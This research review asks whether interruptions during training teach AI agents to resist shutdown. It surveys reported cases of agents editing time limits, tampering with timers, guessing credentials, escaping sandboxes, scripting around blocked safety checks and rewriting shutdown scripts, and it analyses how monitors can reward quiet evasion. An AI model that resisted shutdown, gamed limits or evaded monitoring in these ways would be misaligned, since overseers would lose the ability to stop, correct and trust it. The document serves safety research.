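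The case closest to shutdown avoidance arose through evolution in a population of self-copying computer programs, without planning or reinforcement learning. In 2001, Wilke and others wanted to limit how fast the programs could multiply, so their system regularly paused to measure each program's copying rate and deleted those that copied too quickly. The programs evolved to recognize the test and "play dead" during it, then continued to multiply. The deletions had selected for this behavior by removing programs that lacked it.

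### Language models playing games

Clear examples of a language model stalling to avoid defeat are hard to find. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark of video games, describes a failure called "passive wait", in which Qwen2.5-VL saw no enemies or obstacles on the first screen of a game, wrongly assumed that the game had ended, and waited. This resembles the Tetris pause, but the model was not trying to avoid a loss.

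The harness can also control pausing instead of the model. *Cradle* (2024) describes an agent that plays Red Dead Redemption 2, which runs in real time. The model can take up to a minute to decide what to do, so the harness pauses the game after each set of actions and resumes it before the next.

*VideoGameBench* (2025) limits how long a model can benefit from stalling. To save money, the benchmark ends a run if the screen stays exactly the same for more than 100 steps, or if the model spends $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. A run also ends if the model quits or locks the game. These are rules for testing, so they don't affect the model's weights. But a similar rule in training would make an endless pause useless if the run then counted as a loss.

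### Software agents that changed their limits

The best-known case in software is the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that uses language models to propose research ideas, run experiments and write papers. The paper that introduced it, *The AI Scientist* (2024), reports that when experiments exceeded a time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

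Sakana AI did not train a model to raise its own time limit. Its system ran on existing models, including GPT-4o, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Llama-3, according to *The AI Scientist*, a web page announcing it. When an experiment timed out, the system lost that experiment, but the timeout did not lower a reward used to update the model's weights. The models' training data presumably included many examples of programmers raising a timeout when a job needed longer, so the models could have suggested the same fix without ever having received a lower reward for running out of time.

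It is also unclear whether the system broke a rule. The released prompts contain no instruction to leave the limit alone, and the published screenshot appears to show a limit inside the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit. In the released code, a separate program enforces the limit, and the system cannot change it.

The system had other problems that look more like programming mistakes. It once wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and a person had to intervene. In another run, it filled nearly a terabyte of storage with saved copies of a model. Sakana AI recommends sandboxing to prevent such incidents.

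*CodeScientist* (2025) describes another automated research system, with clearer rules for timeouts. The container ends any experiment that runs for more than 7,200 seconds. If the model keeps hitting that limit, its instructions are to use less data, note the change, and keep the nature of the experiment the same, so it can avoid the timeout only by making the experiment smaller.

A limit that exists only in the prompt is easier to exceed because the agent does not have to disable anything. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), Claude Code was told to make up to 20 attempts at improving a program, but nothing enforced the cap. In one case, it titled its twentieth plan "Final Comprehensive Approach" and then kept experimenting. According to the paper, the agent put better performance ahead of the cap.

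In a student experiment, *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, agents had to write a program that sorted a list within a time limit, and they could edit the files that tested it. Some agents tampered with the time measurement so that their program appeared faster. One wrote in its reasoning, "It's deceptive, but the prompt encourages creativity." The limit applied to the sorting program, so tampering did not give the agents more time to work, but it showed that an agent may change a clock it can access.

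### The shared condition

| Case | Available action | What the ending cost | How the behavior arose | Did the designers remove the option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Pause | Probably a lower score | Planning | No |
| Road Runner | Die on the first level | Nothing, it led to more points | Reinforcement learning | Mostly, by blocking deaths |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Stay on the ladder | All later reward | Reinforcement learning | Not reported |
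| Lerpa | Sit out a hand | Chips, if it played and lost | Learning from play | Yes, for the first 200 hands |
| Self-copying programs | Play dead in the test | Deletion | Evolution | Not reported |
| AI Scientist | Edit the time limit | An unfinished experiment | Existing language model | Yes, in the released code |
| Claude Code | Continue past 20 attempts | Chances to improve the result | Existing language model | Not reported |
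| Sorting task | Tamper with the time measurement | A failed test | Existing language model | No, the files stayed editable |

Most of these programs controlled an action that changed when an attempt, or part of it, ended. The Lerpa player could instead avoid starting a hand, and the sorting agents changed only the recorded time. Control alone did not ensure that a program would prolong an attempt. The Mario program could have avoided the pit, but the penalty for dying was too small to make it do so.

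Only some of these cases are evidence about what training teaches. The Road Runner and Montezuma's Revenge agents show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to control an ending when doing so increases its reward, as the gradient argument predicts. The three language-model cases show that a model may try such an action without first learning it from the task, which matters because training can reinforce only actions the model tries. None of the three experiments trained the model on the results, so they do not show whether training would have made the behavior more common.

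### How often training sandboxes offer such an action

No developer seems to have published the share of training environments in which an agent could extend its own attempt. That share is probably small, because overall limits normally sit outside the sandbox.

The closest measurements concern cheating on verifiers. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, cites a project called TerminalWrench, which found verifiers open to cheating in more than 15% of tasks across five benchmarks. In *SWE-Marathon*'s own audit of 20 tasks, at least one agent tried to cheat in 15, but no exploit earned reward. These attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so cheating on the verifier can also help an agent finish within its budget without changing the limit.

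Reports from training describe similar weaknesses. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, agents obtained the reference source code, so the developers hid the project's history from them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers a model trained partly on coding tasks, also describes agents finding published solutions. The model's developers built a "hack agent" to probe environments for weaknesses, and it found many that they had not seen agents exploit in training. Sandboxes may therefore allow more kinds of cheating than developers notice. A similar search for ways to alter time limits would show more directly how often environments let agents extend their own time.

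Many more environments let an agent stall than let it change the clock, because an agent can use up its turns in any sandbox. If the system masks unfinished attempts, an agent with a doubtful repair can avoid a likely penalty by never submitting it. The Tetris program avoided losing in a similar way, by never letting the last piece fall.

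## What developers have disclosed about their training environments

Only developers could supply several of the figures, including how many sandboxes let an agent extend its own attempt. What they publish depends largely on why they are writing. Developers of open models tend to write engineering papers, which cover crashes and timeouts because these slow down training. Anthropic writes about its training mostly in safety reports, which measure cheating and dishonesty. The best evidence on how attempts end therefore comes from different companies and models than the best evidence on how agents respond to obstacles.

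### Developers that describe their methods

The table compares what several developers have published. A dash marks a blank entry and does not mean the developer has refused to publish the information.

| Developer or project | Limits on attempts | Treatment of crashes | Failure rates | Preemption and weight changes | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | — | Resumes from saved logs | Examples, but no rate | Described in detail | Platform described |
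| Zhipu AI (GLM-5) | — | Removes the attempt, then refills or drops the group | — | Discards attempts that are too out of date | Pipeline described |
| Kuaishou (KAT-Coder) | — | — | Before and after repairs | — | Pipeline described |
| NVIDIA (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | Turn limit for software tasks | — | By cause, not per attempt | — | Released |
| Huawei (LEGO-RL) | Partly | Masks the attempt | Per attempt, for each harness | Continues recent attempts | Some tasks published |
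| Amazon (Rufus-Air) | Partly | Removes the attempt from its group | — | — | Recipe published |
| SWE-Master | Turns, tokens and time | Masks failed starts | Budget overruns early in training | — | — |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Tokens and time | Masks temporary service faults | Timeouts in two runs | — | Open project |

Only the rows for LEGO-RL, SWE-Master and OpenThoughts-Agent give both a rule for scoring interrupted attempts and a rate of interruptions per attempt. An outsider needs both to check whether interruptions reduced the agent's reward in training. None of the three describes how a company trained its flagship model.

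Human intervention has no column because in these accounts it mostly concerns whole runs or finished attempts.

The projects also differ in what they release. DeepSeek published the weights of the models described in *DeepSeek-V4*. Outsiders can use them to test how the finished models behave, but the weights contain no record of how training attempts ended. NVIDIA released the training recipes, data and reinforcement learning environments for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, along with the weights.

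### What outsiders can check

Training code shows whether reward lost when an attempt is interrupted affects the training update. For each reason an attempt can end, a reader can look up the reward, its weight in the update, and whether it counts toward the group's mean. Unplanned errors deserve the closest look, because software often assigns them a default score. The code also shows whether the clock runs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot reach it.

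Code doesn't show how often each rule applies. Outsiders could run a model in NVIDIA's environments and count the timeouts, but the count would depend partly on their own machines and sandbox software, as Yuan and colleagues' comparison showed.

Rates for the original run have to come from its logs, including those of attempts that never reached an update. Those attempts matter most here, and a dataset of finished attempts would omit them. A random sample of the logs is enough to estimate how often common events happen. In a sample of 10,000 attempts, a timeout rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. An event that happens once in 100,000 attempts would probably not appear in that sample, so a developer would have to search for it specifically.

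### Why published failures are a skewed sample

Developers usually write about a fault after fixing it. The KAT-Coder failure rates, for example, appeared alongside the repairs that lowered them. A team that had the same faults but never diagnosed them would have had nothing to report, and a team whose sandboxes rarely fail has little reason to say so.

The disclosed figures may overstate or understate how common interruptions are. Rates measured before a repair overstate how often attempts fail afterward, but the figures also omit faults that nobody has recognized.

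Engineers also look for problems that waste machine time or lower the reward. An agent that learned to avoid interruption would cause neither problem. Its attempts would fail less often and earn more reward, so the change would look like progress.

Suppose 6% of attempts time out early in a training run and 1% at the end, after the developers have repaired the storage system. The repairs, changes in the model's behavior, or both could have lowered the rate. To separate the two effects, the developers could run the early version of the model on the repaired system. If 2% of its attempts time out, the repairs account for four of the five percentage points and the change in the model accounts for the other one. The developers would still have to read the attempts to learn whether the model had become more efficient or had found a way around the limit.

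### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, briefly summarizes the training process and covers the reinforcement learning stage only in a general sentence about the aims of post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the corresponding summary for the next version.

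The card's review of training data is much more informative. For this review, Anthropic used AI models to classify samples of training episodes, its term for attempts. The table gives the results for Mythos 5.1.

| Behavior in training | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task | At least about 20% |
| Cheated and earned reward for it | About 0.06% |
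| Made a clearly false report about its own work | 0.18% |
| Used or looked for credentials it should not have had | 0.43% |

The rows cover different sets of environments, so their ratios are only approximate. The rate of rewarded cheating was lower than the 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. But even a rate of 0.06% would mean about one rewarded cheat every three updates if each update used 512 attempts, as in Du and colleagues' runs.

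The review does not break episodes down by how they ended. Counting endings should be easier than detecting cheating, since a program can read a termination label without judging what the agent was doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, some from reinforcement learning environments, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. A similar search might not be enough to count endings, because a transcript may not record why the attempt stopped, and the count might need the training system's own logs.

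Anthropic also grades training transcripts for expressions of distress. It attributes about 1% of the distress to broken or impossible tasks, and the rest to tasks that were difficult or hard to verify. This is weak evidence about interruptions, because an agent whose attempt has just been cut off can't write anything about it.

Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal discussions, and told it that the company did not want to disclose competitively sensitive information. That instruction may help explain why the card contains more about behavior than about the training system. The model's review described the draft as accurate, with reservations about which findings Anthropic had chosen to include, but it was not an independent audit because it came from Anthropic's own model.

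### Obstacles that training rewarded agents for bypassing

Anthropic found a serious fault in some environments where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. A small share of the tasks opened on a login screen, but the prompt gave no suitable username or password. Training reinforced guessing, because an agent that tried a common combination, such as "admin" and "admin123", could get in and finish the task, while one that stopped at the login screen would fail. In more extreme cases, agents created new access keys to get past the login.

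Anthropic then tested its models on login screens in containers that had not shown this problem in training. Every model tried to guess the credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic measures in about 20% of its attempts. Anthropic concludes that the behavior had spread to new environments. But it compared only production Claude models, so the test doesn't show how a model that never trained on the faulty tasks would behave.

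A locked screen does not end an attempt, but it raises the same concern as the blocked tools in Chen and colleagues' training. In both cases, the agent learns to get around obstacles that someone may have put there on purpose.

In the same training runs, some agents tampered with the infrastructure of their containers. Anthropic gives no example in which this lengthened an attempt, but it suggests that the separation between an agent and the infrastructure that runs it is less reliable in complex environments. For instance, if Anthropic blocks access to a terminal, an agent may still be able to run code through the browser's developer console.

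An audit of all of Anthropic's computer-use environments found that about half either rewarded hacking or were vulnerable to it. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them. Earlier checks had missed the problems partly because they used older models that weren't capable enough to find them. An environment that passes its checks may therefore still be exploited when a more capable model trains in it.

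Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. This figure isn't limited to interruption-like events, and it counts environments, so the share of attempts affected could be higher or lower. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

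Anthropic also tested what models learn from such faults by training one on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, tampered with its own reward function, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree.

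This is fairly strong evidence that habits learned in faulty environments can carry over to quite different situations. But the model trained on a high concentration of environments that rewarded cheating, which is very different from an ordinary run with occasional timeouts. A similar experiment with environments that reward agents for avoiding interruption would be much more relevant to shutdown.

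### A monitor that could interrupt training

After security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier that watches agents during evaluations. If an agent aggressively probes its sandbox, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and then deployed a similar classifier in them. It modified this version "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade" the monitoring, but does not describe the modification or say whether the classifier also ends the task during training.

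The details matter because such a stop would depend on the model's behavior. Suppose the model probes the sandbox openly in 10% of attempts, quietly in another 10%, and not at all in the rest. Probing raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% unless the classifier intervenes, and the classifier catches 90% of open probing but only 10% of quiet probing. The table shows how much training would reinforce or discourage each behavior, on average, under four possible designs.

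| What happens when the classifier detects probing | Open probing | Quiet probing | No probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt ends and scores zero | −0.40 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| The attempt ends and the system masks it and leaves it out of the mean | +0.03 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| The action fails and the attempt continues | 0.00 | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| The system records it and does nothing else | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.06 |

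Training reinforces quiet probing equally in every row. Simply recording the behavior removes the advantage of being quiet, but training then reinforces open probing just as strongly. Masking helps much more if probing is useless. If every kind of attempt succeeded half the time when uninterrupted, training with masking would neither reinforce nor discourage any of the three behaviors. Developers who want to monitor training without teaching evasion therefore also have to remove whatever makes the forbidden behavior rewarding.

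Anthropic has also intervened in whole training runs. In February 2026 it noticed signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview, including notes the model addressed to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

The resumed model kept nothing from the discarded days, so it could not have learned from the rollback. Rollbacks can still select among versions of a model, because developers are more likely to keep a version whose faults they haven't noticed. A few such decisions in a run exert far less pressure than thousands of updates, but masking would not remove their effect because they don't depend on any reward.

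### Evaluation and deployment are separate evidence

Some notable disclosures are about events outside training. Stopping an agent in an evaluation changes its weights only if the developer later uses the result for training.

| Setting | Disclosed event | Direct effect on the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Login screens without credentials | Reinforced guessing |
| Training | A classifier in higher-risk environments | Depends on how the system scores detected attempts |
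| Evaluation | A classifier that ends the task | None |
| Evaluation | Time limits in benchmarks | None |
| Internal use | Checks that block an agent's commands | None |

The event that most resembles an agent avoiding interruption happened during internal use. Anthropic runs some agents with an automatic check on their commands. When that check stopped working, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would execute any command added to a text file, so that it could keep working through future outages. It then saved the method as a reusable skill. Anthropic found agents working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and says they were trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of their own. The incident shows that the model could find a way around a stoppage, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the model for doing so.

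Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is also about events outside training. In one group of cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around restrictions in its web-fetching tool. These restrictions limited what the tool could do but did not limit how long Claude could work.

Time limits in benchmarks are an equally poor guide to the limits Anthropic used when training the model. The *System Card* explains that scores on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, depended heavily on timeouts and computing resources, so version 4.0 allows more time. Another benchmark, FrontierCode, gives agents no information about timeouts.

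Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training and how another test related to training. This matters because a model that behaves well in a test resembling its training may have learned to behave well only in that kind of situation. OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

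OpenAI and Anthropic both track whether models think about how they are being assessed. OpenAI calls written reasoning about matters such as grading and reward "verbalized metagaming." Anthropic found that at the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its longer agentic coding episodes, even though Anthropic counted only cases where the prompt didn't mention one. Models that think about grading this often may also think about time limits, which the same method could measure.

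### The missing numbers

A developer could answer most of the open questions with a short table from its training logs and a few extra tests.

| Figure | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that end for each reason, by type of task and stage of training | How common are interruptions? |
| Reward, weight in the update and place in the baseline for each reason | Does the lost reward reach the model? |
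| Share of the learning signal that falls on interrupted attempts | How strong could the effect be? |
| Interruption rate when an early version of the model runs on the final system | Did the agent's behavior change the rate? |
| Share of environments where a deliberate search finds a way to prevent or delay an ending, and how often agents used it | Could agents avoid interruption directly, and did they? |
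| Share of attempts in which the model reasons about limits or shutdown without a prompt | Does the model plan around endings? |

The third figure needs a definition. One option is to add up the sizes of the advantages, counting masked attempts as zero:

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interrupted}} |A_i|}{\sum_{i} |A_i|}$$

In the login group with three successes, four ordinary failures and one crash that scores zero, the sum is 3.75 and the crash contributes 0.375, so $F$ is 10%. If the other seven attempts all succeed, the sum is 1.75 and the crash contributes 0.875, so $F$ is 50%. One attempt in eight crashes in both groups, but the crash accounts for a much larger share of the signal on the easier task. Even 50% understates the crash's influence, because without it every advantage in that group would be zero. A developer could correct for this by also reporting the number of groups in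 which scores differ only because of an interruption.

Most of these figures would reveal little about a company's tasks or algorithms. Searching for ways to delay an ending would take the most work and would give only a minimum, since Anthropic's audits show that a more capable model can find ways that an earlier one missed.

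## What shutdown experiments reveal about training exposure

Developers have published few of the figures that would show how interruptions affect training, but outsiders can test finished models. A model that learned to avoid interruption during training might also resist shutdown, and some models do resist it in tests. However, several kinds of training could produce this behavior, so its cause is hard to infer.

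### A shutdown script within the model's reach

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Each model solved a list of simple math problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script that shuts the model down. The model could edit this script, and it counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

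Thorstad reports results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. They resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when given no instructions about it. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction."

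Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where a developer sets general rules, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. This figure probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt, since it is well above Grok 4's 72%. OpenAI has said that it trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so anyone inferring that training from these results would conclude the opposite.

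Models also differed widely. In the first round of tests, in 2025, o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 trials, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never did, with or without an instruction to allow shutdown. Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. This is fair for trials where the user asked the model to comply, but GPT-5 and o3 resisted just as readily without that request.

The researchers suggested that training might be responsible, because models in training try many strategies and learn to get around obstacles. Environments with injected faults or locked login screens could reward this persistence, so a model could learn it without ever losing reward to an interruption.

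### What clearer instructions changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. The team used a stricter measure, counting any response other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, even if the model only submitted its answers early or read the script.

| What the team told Gemini | Episodes in which it complied |
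|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and the way to comply is to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning included the claim that it had to finish the main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these failures, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

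The wording that produced full compliance both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply. It included the explanation because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept shutdown by doing nothing, so some of the earlier failures were probably misunderstandings. The same wording ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 samples each. The original researchers' clearest prompts worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the test, so the result depends on exact phrasing.

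One critic objected that the test still shows the reasoning that safety researchers worry about, in which the model works out that staying on will help it finish the task and acts on this unless an instruction outweighs it. Developers can forbid shutdown resistance in a prompt, but they cannot list every other harmful shortcut. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the results require only narrow instrumental reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would keep it from finishing the particular task in the prompt, and that they give no extra evidence of a general drive toward self-preservation.

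The critic doubted that this distinction makes models much safer, since a model could work out in each new session that staying on is useful. The team member thought it mattered a great deal, because a developer who can set the model's goal in a prompt can also set limits on how to pursue it. Both accounts attribute resistance to the model's current task and do not require any history of interruptions.

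Another commentator linked the behavior more directly to training, proposing that models act as though a hidden grader will score them at the end. The commentator tested this with a prompt that awarded points for finishing the task but, once a shutdown notice arrived, only for shutting down. Under this prompt, adding a warning that the model would never run again did not noticeably increase resistance, whereas the same kind of warning had increased it substantially in the original tests. This favors a learned habit of completing tasks over a survival drive, although the commentator had developed the prompt on two of the models tested.

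### Models of late 2026

Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded agent work. In their main experiment, the model could check a request's digital signature before deciding whether to obey. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on one set of bug-fixing tasks, 3.6% on terminal tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

The table gives results for the terminal tasks. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers hid a fake stop request in a file or database result. The right response was to keep working.

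| Model | Did not comply, no signature check | Did not comply, signature check available | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

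Fable 5's resistance fell from 23% to zero with no change in its training. The model also ignored nearly all the fake requests, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was caution about instructions from an unknown sender. On the terminal tasks with a signature check available, doubt about the request was also the most common stated reason for non-compliance, at 38.6%, though most of those cases came from Qwen.

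Some models disobeyed requests they had verified. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of non-compliant responses, or slightly under 1% of all responses, came after the system had confirmed the signature. Some of the non-compliance was due to confusion about the available commands, since 18.5% of non-compliant responses agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

These results also weaken the suggestion that models resist budget warnings because they were trained with token budgets. Budget warnings produced the most non-compliance when models could not check the sender. When requests were signed, budget warnings still produced the most on the bug-fixing tasks (1.5%), but scheduled shutdowns (6.4%) and production emergencies (6.1%) produced more on the terminal tasks. The emergency request is a notice that another job is preempting the agent's task. Agents almost never see such a notice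 in training, so they are unlikely to have learned to resist it from actual preemptions.

Models still tamper with shutdown at high rates in tests that give them access to the shutdown mechanism. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without external guardrails and 12% with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but had no say in the findings. The model often recognized the shutdown benchmark as a test, and Concordia AI advises caution when interpreting the result.

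DeepSeek's training system resumes preempted agents from where they stopped, so preemption should not reduce their reward. A model can therefore rewrite scripts at a high rate even when its developer handles this kind of interruption well. Other interruptions, such as time limits, may still contribute to the behavior.

凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI disclosure, describes an example from real use. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the outage, and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move to the new setup. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misalignment, but said models that prepare for shutdown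 could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious human assistant might have done much the same, apart from considering the restart.

### Why the behavior does not identify its cause

At least five explanations predict some resistance. Only one of them requires interruptions during training.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits it | Requires interruptions in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded persistence | Models resisted when work was unfinished | No |
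| The model imitates stories about AI from its pretraining text | A warning that the model would never run again increased resistance | No |
| The instructions conflict | Ranking them produced full compliance | No |
| The model doubts who sent the request | Signature checks usually reduced non-compliance | No |
| Training penalized interruptions | Budget warnings produced the most non-compliance in some settings | Yes |

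The available tests do little to distinguish the effects of penalized interruptions from those of other interruptions. An interruption in training reduces reward only if it comes before the work is finished, so an agent that had learned from such losses should still comply with a shutdown once it is done. Gemini's willingness to shut down after submitting its answers is therefore weak evidence against a learned aversion to interruption. Full compliance under a clear instruction doesn't rule out a learned habit of resisting shutdown either, because the instruction may override it.

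A rough calculation shows how little the mere existence of resistance reveals. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that penalized interruptions helped shape a model. If they did, a shutdown test would find some resistance 90% of the time. If they did not, the other causes would still produce some 80% of the time. After seeing resistance, the probability rises only from 30% to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 33\%.$$

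Finding no resistance would be more informative, since it would lower the probability to about 18% using the same numbers, but it would not settle the question either. Fable 5 complied with every signed request on the terminal tasks, but it might have lost reward through thousands of timeouts and then learned from other training to obey its operators. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers have to train copies of the same model with different amounts of exposure and compare them.

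### Training agents to be neutral about stopping

Thornley and other researchers have done this with a reward designed to make agents accept shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) aims for an agent that has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent should do its work well however long it runs, without favoring a longer run.

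In one example, an agent moves around a small grid and shuts down after two steps, which is enough time to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses a button, it gets one more step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead. With an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, the agent learns to press the button every time.

The alternative, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, puts the agent in the same grid many times in a row. For collecting a coin of value $c$ in run $i$, it pays

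$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The fraction $c/m$ compares the coin with $m$, the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run are each worth 1 before the factor in front is applied. That factor reduces the reward when the agent repeats a length. In it, $a$ is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1.

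Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent has collected the best coin in a short run every time so far. The table gives the reward for the best coin in its next run.

| Run | Short again | Switch to long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.17 |

Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 15.9, while one that chooses randomly between the two lengths earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent cannot alternate because it cannot remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect the best coin available.

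Cullen and colleagues measure two things. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly it chooses between lengths:

$$-\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the probability of a run of length $l$. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits its choices equally.

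Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids with two algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. Agents trained with the ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0. Those trained with DReST reached 0.75 under PPO and 0.77 under A2C, which corresponds to choosing one of two lengths a little under 80% of the time and the other length otherwise. The DReST agents also scored higher on usefulness in the new grids, at 0.74 compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The researchers think that learning to choose randomly may have kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

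To test language models, the researchers turned the grid into a multiple-choice question and trained Llama-3.2-3B on 400 versions of it. On 1,000 new questions with higher coin values, the model trained with the ordinary reward chose the long run every time. The DReST model chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and it always took the higher-value coin for the length it had chosen.

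The models then answered 100 questions in which they could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. This drop is hard to interpret, because a model that had merely learned to pick randomly between two answers would score about 50%.

The researchers dealt with this problem in a later round of experiments. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on questions from 40 families of tasks, and tested whether the models would give up points to make a longer run more likely. Suppose a run has a 50% chance of ending early, and the model scores 2 in a short run or 10 in a long one. By giving up 1 point in either case, it could lower the chance of an early end to 10%. This would raise its expected score from 6 to 8.2, but a neutral agent should refuse because it would score less in a run of either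 length.

Before DReST training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Afterward, they were 0.30 and 0.23, which are too far below one half to be explained by random choice. The training questions offered only runs of a definite length, so the models had applied what they learned to a new kind of choice. Llama applied it too broadly and became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score in runs of every length.

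These experiments are the most direct evidence here that reward can change how a language model treats its own shutdown. But the models answered short written questions instead of working in a sandbox, and the training was designed to produce neutrality, not to imitate accidental crashes or timeouts. The model that influenced the overseer 91% of the time was trained with a reward that favored longer runs. Without the score of an untrained copy, we can't tell how much that training contributed.

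### An experiment on ordinary interruptions

A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same harness, while varying how often interruptions occur, how the system scores them, and whether the agent can do anything about them. The last two matter most, because the theory predicts that they change what the agent learns even when interruptions are equally frequent.

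| Interruptions in training | Scoring | Expected effect during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Comparison group |
| Random | Zero | Slower learning, no avoidance |
| Preventable by finishing sooner | Zero | Faster work |
| Preventable by changing a setting in the sandbox | Zero | The agent changes the setting, if it ever tries this |
| Preventable by changing a setting in the sandbox | The attempt resumes and keeps its normal score | No incentive to change the setting |

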